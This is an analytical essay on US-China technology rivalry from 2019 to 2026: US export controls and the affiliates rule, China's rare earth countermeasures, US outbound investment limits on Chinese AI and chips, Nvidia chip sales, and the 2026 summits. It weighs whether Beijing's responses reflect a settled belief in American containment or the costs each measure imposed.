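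The same notice lists 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories, from Belgium to Vietnam. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to name each of them because a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. Any new subsidiary would therefore be exempt until BIS listed it, and BIS later added 46 more affiliates. In May 2020 BIS extended the controls to certain goods made abroad, if suppliers knew they were going to the listed Huawei companies (Bureau of Industry and Security 2020). Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of its best chips, and by November it had sold its budget phone brand.

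Beijing hinted at more retaliation than it carried out. Four days after the listing took effect, Xi toured a rare earth magnet company in Jiangxi province, and many foreign observers took the visit as a reminder that China could withhold rare earths. On 31 May 2019 the commerce ministry announced that it would create its own blacklist, the "unreliable entity list". It did not publish rules for the list until September 2020 or name any companies until February 2023, when it added two American arms makers over their sales to Taiwan.

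The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and ten related companies to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) is milder on SMIC than the earlier notice was on Huawei. It presumes denial of a licence only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and allows case-by-case review for everything else. SMIC was mostly making older chips at the time. A Commerce official called the limit "a forward-looking technology redline" and said SMIC would certainly need an American tool to reach that level, according to Export Compliance Daily (2020). SMIC got past 10 nanometres with the machines it could obtain, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip.

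SMIC was one of 77 additions that day. BIS listed others for supplying the Chinese military, building up reefs in the South China Sea, helping with repressive surveillance, or stealing trade secrets. BIS could fairly say that each listing had its own reason, but a Chinese official reading the whole notice might reasonably see a general campaign.

The December 2024 entity listings included many Chinese makers of chip tools. They came with the second big tightening of the chip rule, to which Beijing responded overnight by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. The Chinese notice on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) also covered superhard materials and brought stricter checks on graphite buyers, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Its ban on dual-use exports to American military users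 is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### The affiliates rule

BIS published the affiliates rule on 29 September 2025 and put it into effect the same day, taking public comments only afterwards. It argued that listed companies were setting up new firms to get around their listings, and that it could not keep up by listing each one. It therefore borrowed a test from Treasury sanctions, under which a foreign company automatically faces the same restrictions if one or more listed organisations own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. BIS also asked whether the threshold should be lower.

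Suppose that companies A and B are both on the list:

- A owns 50 percent of C. The rule covers C, because exactly half is enough. At 49 percent the rule would not cover C automatically, but a seller would have to treat the large stake as a warning sign and investigate.
- A owns 30 percent of D, and B owns 25 percent. Neither owns half, but BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners, and 55 percent is over the line. BIS's own example uses stakes of 35 and 15 percent, which only just reach it.
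- D owns 50 percent of E. The rule covers E as well, because D now counts as a restricted owner. Yet A and B together have an economic share of only 27.5 percent in E.
- A owns 49 percent of F and 40 percent of G, and F owns the other 60 percent of G. A's economic share of G is 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40, or about 69 percent, but G probably escapes. F is just short of the threshold, so its stake in G doesn't count. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the Treasury handles such a case this way and expects BIS to do the same.

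If A and B are on the list under different terms, the stricter terms apply to D, whichever of them holds the larger stake.

The rule moved much of the work of identifying restricted buyers from the government to exporters. Until then an exporter could check a buyer's name against a public list. Now the list was incomplete, so the exporter also had to find out who owned the buyer, and was liable even for innocent mistakes. If the exporter knew that a listed company held a stake but could not establish its size, it had to resolve the doubt or seek permission. The rule also reached foreign branches. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* includes BIS's example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia.

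The affiliates rule reached Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. Nexperia had never been on the list itself, but Commerce had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in the December 2024 batch. Nexperia now faced Wingtech's restrictions, apart from some dealings that BIS permitted until 28 November.

### From the rule to the Busan truce

The rule arrived in the middle of a trade truce. In May 2025, after each side had raised tariffs above 100 percent, the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut them, and in August they extended the arrangement to 10 November. Their negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September, and Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 19 September. Events then moved quickly:

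| Date in 2025 | Washington and its allies | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | BIS puts the affiliates rule into effect | Commerce ministry condemns it and promises to respond |
| 30 September | The Dutch government takes powers over Nexperia's decisions | |
| 4 October | | Bars Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting |
| 9 October | | Announces six sets of export controls, most of them on rare earths |
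| 10 October | Trump threatens an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November, and controls on critical software | Announces port fees on American ships and an antitrust case against the chip designer Qualcomm |
| 12 October | Trump softens his tone | Commerce ministry blames the affiliates rule, among other measures |
| 14 October | Starts charging port fees on Chinese ships | Starts its own port fees and sanctions five American units of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder |
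| 25–26 October | Negotiators meet in Kuala Lumpur | Negotiators meet in Kuala Lumpur |
| 30 October | Trump meets Xi in Busan, South Korea | Xi meets Trump |
| 7 November | | Suspends the six sets of controls |
| 10 November | Suspends the affiliates rule | |

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Its exporters had needed licences for seven of the metals since April 2025. The October notices added five more and also restricted processing technology, industrial diamonds and some battery materials.

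The notice that most alarmed foreign governments covered goods made outside China. From 1 December, a Japanese company selling magnets to a German factory would have needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the magnets' value. China was claiming a power over foreign-made goods that the United States had already used against Huawei and on advanced chips. The ministry said it would generally refuse applications for military users, companies on its control lists, and any firm those companies owned by half or more. This last rule resembled the US 50 percent test, which Beijing had bitterly opposed. The ministry also said it would review case by case any sale for the most advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

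The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview on 30 October, although BIS had written the rule (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). The White House published a fact sheet two days later. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as one half of an exchange with China. It was wider than the exchange required, since it applied to affiliates in every country (Thompson Hine, 2025). Washington also halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods, paused its port fees and dropped its threat of a 100 percent tariff, while China paused its own port fees and promised to buy American soybeans.

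Neither government repealed its main measure. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the pause. BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on 5 November, keeping the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Four days later, Beijing announced its own extension to the same date, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the other measures China kept on hold, including its port fees, its sanctions on the Hanwha units and its measures against 11 American firms on the unreliable entity list and 16 on its export control list. The December 2024 ban is on hold a little longer, until 27 January.

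Many restrictions remain despite these pauses. Huawei, SMIC and the companies listed in December 2024 are still on the Entity List, and Chinese exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025. Even the 16 American firms have not returned to ordinary trade, because Chinese suppliers must still apply for permission to sell them dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

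Official language has hardly moved either. On 12 November 2026, three days after the extension, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China firmly opposed "discriminatory lists of various kinds" and the suppression of Chinese institutions (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). Mao called China's position consistent, and its wording has been. A week later Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the disputes they had not settled.

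### Why Beijing hit back so hard

Xi's language about the United States was a poor guide to what his government would do, which suggests that China's response did not depend on how sure its leaders were of American hostility. When he accused the United States of containment in March 2023, China had done almost nothing in reply to the chip rule. In October 2025 it threatened the supply chains of most of the industrial world, yet three weeks later in Busan Xi told Trump that China's revival was compatible with making America great again.

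The rule's breadth is one plausible cause. On 12 October the commerce ministry complained that it affected thousands of Chinese companies. Beijing had every reason to make the number sound large, but it seems closer to the truth than BIS's estimate that a year without the rule would mean only 245 fewer licence applications. A supplier that faces a presumption of denial, and liability for innocent mistakes, will usually drop the customer instead of applying, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the harm.

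The rule's breadth would also explain why Beijing reacted more strongly to it than to the Huawei listing, which damaged one very important company. After September 2025, any listing could spread through a whole corporate group without further notice, and a Chinese firm could become off limits overnight because of who owned it. This greater damage could account for the stronger reaction even if China's leaders thought no worse of American intentions than before.

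The commerce ministry put as much weight on the truce. It said that in the 20 days after the Madrid talks the United States had added more Chinese organisations to its lists, widened the lists with the affiliates rule and pressed ahead with the port fees, and that these steps had spoiled the atmosphere for negotiation. Washington could point out that the joint statement from Geneva committed the American side only on tariffs. Still, the rule took effect without warning ten days after the presidents had spoken, which would annoy most governments.

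If this complaint was sincere, it counts against the argument that Beijing was already convinced of US containment, because officials who were sure that Washington would never stop would not have felt betrayed. But Chinese officials could have expected both long-term hostility and a quiet autumn, and I suspect, as far as an outsider can tell, that many did. The complaint may also have been a way to justify something they had already decided to do.

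There is strong evidence that Beijing had prepared the measures before the affiliates rule. China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 8 October 2025, and China's Ministry of Commerce issued the six notices on the first working day after it. The two working days between the affiliates rule and the holiday were too few to draft a worldwide licensing system. Reports that the US Commerce Department was considering a 50 percent rule had also circulated for months, so Beijing had time to plan a reply, including its own version of the 50 percent test.

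China had already laid the legal groundwork with an export control law in 2020 and regulations, effective December 2024, that gave the commerce ministry power over foreign-made goods with Chinese content. Beijing also had reason to think its controls could win concessions. When it began requiring export licenses for the seven rare earths in April 2025, car factories abroad ran short of magnets within weeks, and by early July Washington had lifted new curbs on selling chip design software to China.

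The start dates of the October controls suggest that Beijing meant to bargain with them. Most were due to begin on 8 November or 1 December, after the expected meeting between Trump and Xi and close to the truce's expiry on 10 November. Apart from the technology controls, few had taken effect when Beijing suspended them. China's strongest countermeasure was therefore largely a threat, but a credible one, because foreign buyers had already experienced shortages that spring.

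China's preparation best explains the form and speed of its response, but only partly explains the timing. The affiliates rule and the coming summit probably both affected that. Without the rule, China would quite likely have used its rare earth leverage at some point in the following year, though perhaps less sweepingly. If so, the rule did help provoke the response, but less than the sequence of dates suggests.

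The already-convinced argument is more persuasive about why China built these controls than about why it used them. Its defenders could accept nearly all of this evidence and still say that Chinese leaders spent years building the controls because they were convinced of American hostility, and that any pretext for using them would have served. The building does go back at least to the ZTE and Huawei cases. But Beijing shelved the controls within a month, in a deal that included the suspension of the rule it had complained about. Washington made other concessions in the same deal, so the effect of suspending the rule can't be isolated, but a fixed response would not have been negotiable.

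The case supports the qualitative-escalation argument less than it might seem to. China's response escalated sharply, but no allied government had joined the affiliates rule, and the rule had nothing to do with reaching AGI. Allies were involved only through their companies. Dutch court papers showed that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption, though the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. The rule differed from earlier listings in the number of Chinese firms it would hurt immediately. A joint AGI project might hurt none when it was announced, unless its members also agreed to cut China off from something.

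The episode also gave Beijing a reason to threaten to withhold rare earths again. American officials had long insisted that export controls were a national security matter and not for trading, yet they traded one in Busan. Chinese leaders' opinion of the United States may not have changed, but they now knew that such a threat could make it suspend a security rule within weeks.

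## Restrictions on US investment in Chinese technology

Washington has restricted American investment as well as exports, and Beijing has responded to the investment limits almost entirely in words. It did so even after the latest and toughest proposal, which came a year after China's rare earth controls had helped win a concession from Washington. This mild response is easy to explain if Chinese leaders were already convinced that US policy is containment, because they would have learned nothing new about American intentions from the limits. But the limits may also have done China very little harm.

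### Banned and notifiable deals

On 9 August 2023 President Biden signed an executive order restricting American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's regulations implementing the order took effect on 2 January 2025 and also cover Hong Kong and Macau. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) explains that the order was concerned not only with money but also with the "intangible benefits" American investors bring that help companies succeed, such as contacts and management advice.

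The regulations ban some deals outright. They allow others, called notifiable deals, if the investor reports them to the Treasury within 30 days. No official approves a deal in advance. Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* explains that American investors must research the Chinese company themselves and work out which rules apply.

For quantum computing, the Treasury bans nearly all the deals it covers. For chips, it bans investment in the more advanced work and requires notice for other design, manufacturing and packaging. For AI, the answer depends on what a system is for and how much computing went into training it. An investor may not back a developer whose system is meant for certain uses, such as military ones, whatever its size. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule* gives the computing thresholds:

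- above 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the deal is banned;
- above 10²⁴ operations, it is banned if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA;
- above 10²³ operations, it is notifiable.

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy $20 million of new shares in each of two Chinese start-ups that make general-purpose chatbots. The computation used to train a model is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of training in seconds.

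- The first start-up trained its model on 2,000 chips for 60 days, with each chip averaging 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips did 10¹⁸ operations a second, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is about 5.2 × 10²⁴. The fund can buy the shares but must notify the Treasury.
- The second start-up used 8,000 of the same chips for the same 60 days, which comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁵. The fund cannot buy the shares.

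If the first start-up had trained its model mainly on DNA, the fund could not invest in it either, because 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations is above the lower limit for biological data. The first start-up's chips would pass the notification threshold in only about 28 hours.

### What Congress added

The programme rested on an executive order, which a president could have revoked, until it became law on 18 December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Congress had attached the act to the annual defence bill. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the act extends the restrictions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro's government remained in power, Venezuela. It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and the Treasury may add further technologies, as Newsroom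 America's *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reports.

As of early December 2026, the January 2025 rules still apply because the Treasury has not finished the new regulations the act requires. It published a draft on 22 October 2026, is taking comments until 7 December, and must issue a final version by 13 March 2027.

The draft is much stricter on AI:

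| What the Chinese company develops | Rules since January 2025 | Draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model above 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| A model above 10²³ operations but not above 10²⁵, with no restricted use and not mainly biological data | Notifiable | Banned |
| A smaller model with no restricted use | Allowed | Banned |

Under the draft, the fund could not buy shares in either start-up. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single number to identify the advanced models. The draft uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, to cover anything that runs on a model, including factory robots and drones, so the wording is no sign that the Treasury has begun to regulate AGI in particular.

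The Treasury also proposes to ban investment in a wide range of biotechnology, including companies that use biological systems to make medicines. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) notes that a deal that would otherwise only have to be reported to the Treasury becomes illegal if the company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The draft still has large gaps. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that it exempts investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases.

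### What Beijing said

When Biden signed the order in August 2023, China's commerce ministry said it was gravely concerned and reserved the right to take measures. Xi mentioned investment screening only in passing when he complained to Biden that November.

The ministry's reply to the October 2026 draft was almost the same as its 2023 reply. Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026) quotes "grave concern" and "firm opposition", and the ministry again reserved the right to respond. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 published the Chinese text in *商务部新闻发言人就美发布新版对外投资限制拟议规则答记者问* (2026). In it, the ministry accuses Washington of discrimination and of stretching the idea of national security, but does not use the word *ezhi* (containment).

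The ministry's one new charge was that the draft went against the consensus the two presidents had reached. Like its complaint about the affiliates rule, this implies that Beijing expected some restraint from Washington, or at least found it useful to say so.

In a call on 6 November with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The two sides also agreed to keep using their regular trade talks. Three days later Beijing extended the suspension of its rare earth controls, as it had agreed in September. No Chinese countermeasure appears to have followed the 2023 order or the 2025 rules, and none had followed the draft by early December 2026.

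### China's own limits on American money

China has meanwhile restricted some of the same deals for its own reasons. The case that prompted this was Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders that had moved its registration to Singapore. In 2025 the US Treasury reviewed an investment in Manus by Benchmark, an American venture firm, but Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify the review because Manus was no longer formally Chinese. Beijing became concerned later, when Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for $2 billion.

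The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, led an investigation into possible illegal foreign investment and technology exports in Meta's purchase of Manus. Chinese critics of the sale had lamented the loss of valuable AI technology to a geopolitical rival, according to The Edge Singapore. On 27 April 2026 the commission's investment security office banned the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under the country's 2021 security review rules.

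Chinese regulators also acted on smaller investments. In April 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that they had told several private technology firms, including the AI start-ups Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. They had reportedly decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* traces these instructions to the Manus sale.

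Beijing also moved to limit the investment and technology leaving China. In spring 2025, during the tariff dispute, China's planning agency told its branches to hold off approving Chinese companies' investments in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Companies From Investing in US as Tensions Rise* (2025) suggested that this could give Beijing leverage in trade talks. On 16 October 2026, six days before the Treasury published its draft, two Chinese ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, and that exporting models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could require permission.

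Few of these steps look like countermeasures to the American investment rules. Blocking the Manus purchase did some harm to Meta, but Beijing was trying to keep a company and its technology, and it acted more than a year after the rules took effect. The October export proposal came before the Treasury's draft, although Chinese officials had known since the previous December that stricter American rules were coming. The clearest attempt to gain leverage, the 2025 hold on investment in the United States, came during a tariff dispute.

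### The Board of Investment

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House (2026) described the Board of Investment as a government-to-government forum for investment issues, so the two governments could in principle discuss these restrictions there. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit* that neither government had given details of how the boards would work.

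Chinese officials welcomed the idea. In July, Meng Huating of the commerce ministry said the boards would help move economic talks from "crisis-style response" to regular management, according to 中国网's *商务部：中美双方将尽快商定具体产品降税安排并推动实施* (2026), a state news report. In September the ministry promised regular discussion of investment opportunities and obstacles, but only within each country's laws (商务部, 2026). That condition leaves the Treasury's rules and China's security reviews outside the board's power.

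On 10 November 2026, Bessent similarly said that the board would deal with market access for American companies and more predictability for Chinese ones, and that the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). His department had proposed the ban on AI investment less than three weeks earlier. The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). The Board of Investment does not appear to have met yet.

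### Conviction or low cost

The dates fit well with the argument that Beijing already saw US policy as containment. Xi had accused the United States of containment five months before Biden signed the order, so the order gave him little reason to change his mind. The ministry's standard wording also hardly changed in three years, though set phrases are weak evidence of what Beijing thinks.

The case that the restrictions cost little is somewhat stronger. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, fewer than five a month across chips and AI. In *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (January 2026), Skadden expected the new law to have no major effect on American investment abroad, but that was before the Treasury proposed its blanket AI ban. American money may have been scarce anyway. The Next Web's *China plans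 to block US investment in its top AI firms* describes Chinese AI start-ups as already short of options because of signals from American regulators.

These figures could understate the harm. Notifications cover only deals that went ahead, so they leave out any fund that stopped investing in Chinese AI in 2023 because it expected the rules. China can also replace American money more easily than American contacts and advice, and nobody has a good measure of their value.

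Beijing's instructions to Moonshot and StepFun are better evidence, because a government that badly needed American money would hardly tell its leading AI start-ups to turn it down. The instructions suggest that by 2026 the Treasury was partly banning investment that Beijing did not want either. They are weaker evidence about 2023, and Beijing may have known that refusing the money would hurt but accepted this for the sake of security.

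Beijing answered the affiliates rule with sweeping controls but the Treasury's draft with only a statement. The milder response seems to reflect how little the draft harms China, since it has not taken effect, unlike the affiliates rule, and it concerns money that Beijing was already turning away. Neither a new view of American intentions nor a lack of leverage easily explains the difference. However, Beijing may also have wanted to protect the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, and it may be waiting for the final version.

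If Beijing stayed calm only because the investment limits were cheap, its calm says little about how it would respond to an allied consortium.

Both explanations predict a quiet response to a measure that costs China little, so the investment rules have not yet shown which is right. The biotechnology ban might do so. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury worries about cutting American drug companies off from Chinese innovation while European ones remain free to invest, which suggests that these deals are worth something to both sides. If the Treasury keeps the biotechnology ban in March 2027 and Beijing retaliates against it but not against the AI ban, cost is the more likely explanation. A quiet response to both would support the argument that Beijing was already convinced, provided that the biotechnology ban was really hurting Chinese firms.

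Researchers could also compare Chinese AI start-ups that had American backers before August 2023 with similar ones that did not. If the first group kept raising money on equally good terms, the rules did them little harm. Internal Party documents from August 2023 would be more direct evidence, since they could show whether officials treated the order as a surprise, but they are unlikely to become public soon.

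## The easing of 2025 and 2026: chip sales and summits

Washington has sometimes loosened its policy too. Easing tests Beijing's belief in containment better than another restriction does, because a leader who is already 90 percent sure of containment cannot become much surer. In 2025 and 2026 Washington offered China much better AI chips than its rules had allowed, and in 2026 Trump and Xi met three times. Beijing welcomed the meetings but showed little enthusiasm for the chips.

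### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the American limits. It scores about 2,400 on the 2022 measure of processing power, half the limit of 4,800, but it is good at running already trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked its sale to China anyway. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three researchers in Shanghai, cites Nvidia's figures of about $2.5 billion in H20s that it could not deliver in one quarter and up to $8 billion in losses in the next.

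In July the administration reversed itself. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded Trump that the United States would do better if China depended on American chips than if China had none. In August Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from chip sales to China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on CNBC that the United States would sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". "Addicted" was a poor choice of word, since Britain had once forced China to accept opium imports. Chinese officials soon told developers not to buy the H20 and to use domestic or older chips instead. The internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, hidden features that would let outsiders track or disable the chips, and a few weeks later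 it told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

It is hard to learn from this episode whether Beijing's view of US policy can change, because the Americans had presented the sale in a way that fit containment. Lutnick had more or less described selling China second-best chips so that it wouldn't develop its own, and a hostile power could sensibly do the same. The April block had also shown that Washington could cut off the supply overnight, and later permission to sell couldn't change that.

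### The H200

Trump made a much larger concession in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the 2022 measure, more than three times the old limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

BIS issued the detailed rules in January 2026. They require sellers to pay the government its share and to send the chips through the United States for testing. In May, while Trump was in Beijing, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about 10 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Lenovo. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, for a total of perhaps 750,000. Nvidia had not delivered any when Fudan University published its analysis on 25 May. It is less clear how many have arrived since.

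Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers think he mistook effect for cause, and that the American conditions made the deals hard to complete. Testing in the United States raised fears that someone would tamper with the chips, and paying the fee could amount to accepting Washington's authority over China's supply chains.

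The researchers also doubt that American aims had changed. They see the approvals as a compromise by a government that wanted to keep the Chinese market without giving China a dependable supply of computing power. Some evidence supports this view. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. A White House memo had accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. A House committee had also advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking tools.

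### Distrust or protection

Beijing may have been cool because it distrusted American motives, or because it wanted to shield Chinese chipmakers from a stronger competitor.

The quick reaction to Lutnick and the questions about back doors both suggest distrust. Dependence on Taiwan may have added to it. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS points out that buying H200s would tie Chinese AI to supply chains that run through Taiwan.

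The timing fits protection of Chinese chipmakers better than distrust of the United States. Xi accused the United States of containment in March 2023, yet Chinese companies kept buying the chips Nvidia made for China through 2023 and 2024, including the H800s DeepSeek used to train its models, with at most informal discouragement from Beijing. If distrust alone explained Beijing's decision to warn companies off Nvidia's chips, it should have done so then. By 2025 companies had more domestic alternatives. Chinese products made up more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in China that year, according to Fudan University, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on Huawei's chips.

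However, many governments subsidise chipmakers without distrusting their suppliers, and few would tell AI companies that are short of computing power to turn down the best chips on offer. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that China's leading AI companies want the H200 for work that Chinese chips can't yet do, so keeping it from them hurts. Most likely, Beijing viewed American intent much the same way in 2023 as in 2025, and better domestic chips made it practical to act on that view.

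Lee also describes a dispute inside the Chinese government between security hawks, who would accept American chips only as a stopgap, and development boosters, who want more computing power now. She expects the number of H200s that arrive, and what companies use them for, to show which camp is winning. If the boosters won, Beijing would be relying on an American supplier for growth, which it would be unlikely to do if it were certain that Washington meant to stop that growth.

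### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president since 2017. *New vision set out for bilateral engagement* (Cao, 2026), a state newspaper's account, reports that the presidents agreed to work toward a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), uses nearly the same phrase but is mostly about trade. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year, and would address American concerns about rare earth shortages. The fact sheet does not mention AI or chips.

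*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and shows that they meant different things by "strategic stability". In Washington the term usually refers to lowering the risk of war between rivals. In Beijing's account it also meant keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House left out. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) describes the wording as a Chinese formulation that the White House echoed. However, Junmin Wang, a sociologist in the DigiChina forum, says the American government had already adopted the plain term "strategic stability" in February.

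The presidents also agreed to restart official talks on AI, which had lapsed after a single round in Geneva in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Americans could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead over China was of the utmost importance. He wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Bessent was due to lead a round of AI talks shortly beforehand (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). After the summit, the White House announced another meeting of the AI dialogue by November and a "bilateral communication channel for SI [superintelligence] incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify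 using the channel and what notice each side would give. Both governments confirmed the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the visit in broader terms. Wang said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", and that a fair relationship meant, among other things, "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". This is close to the opposite of Jake Sullivan's 2022 call for as large a lead as possible, and of what Bessent had said in May.

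The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for stronger communication and coordination on AI safety risks, so that AI always stays under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the new relationship, and Xi warned Trump to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan. Trump's public remarks were warmer and vaguer. According to Ng, he told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them ran their countries. Ng also notes that Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

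American pressure continued throughout the easing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the May visit, Washington sanctioned three Chinese satellite imagery firms and several refineries that bought Iranian oil. Beijing ordered its companies not to comply with the sanctions, but still held the summit. It also went ahead with the summit in Shenzhen, just after Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

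### Buying time, or less than certain

Liu argues that Xi can afford to buy aircraft and soybeans if he gets time, predictability and recognition in return, and that he wants the time to strengthen his position. On this reading, Xi's belief that the US is containing China hasn't changed, and the summits help China through the years in which it still needs foreign technology and markets.

Asia Times (2026) reported that before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. According to the same report, they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI. Beijing's concessions were easy to reverse. It suspended its newest rare earth controls for only two more months and could bring them back in January.

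The other reading is that Chinese leaders believe this but aren't certain. If they are 90 percent sure, they still see a one in ten chance that Washington would settle for less than containment, and a summit is an easy way to find out. Wang Yi's definition of fairness makes more sense on this reading, because there is little point in asking for restraint from a government that will never show any. Even if Beijing expects no restraint, though, the definition might be useful as a standard it could later accuse Washington of breaking.

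Chinese specialists who work on the AI talks write as though American conduct were still open to influence. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that the two countries' measures against each other's technology could undermine the dialogue, and suggests that they avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Xiao, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda. An American observer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, expected Beijing to wait and see whether Washington's actions would undermine its words. That would suggest Beijing had not quite made up its mind, although it would lose nothing by waiting even if it had.

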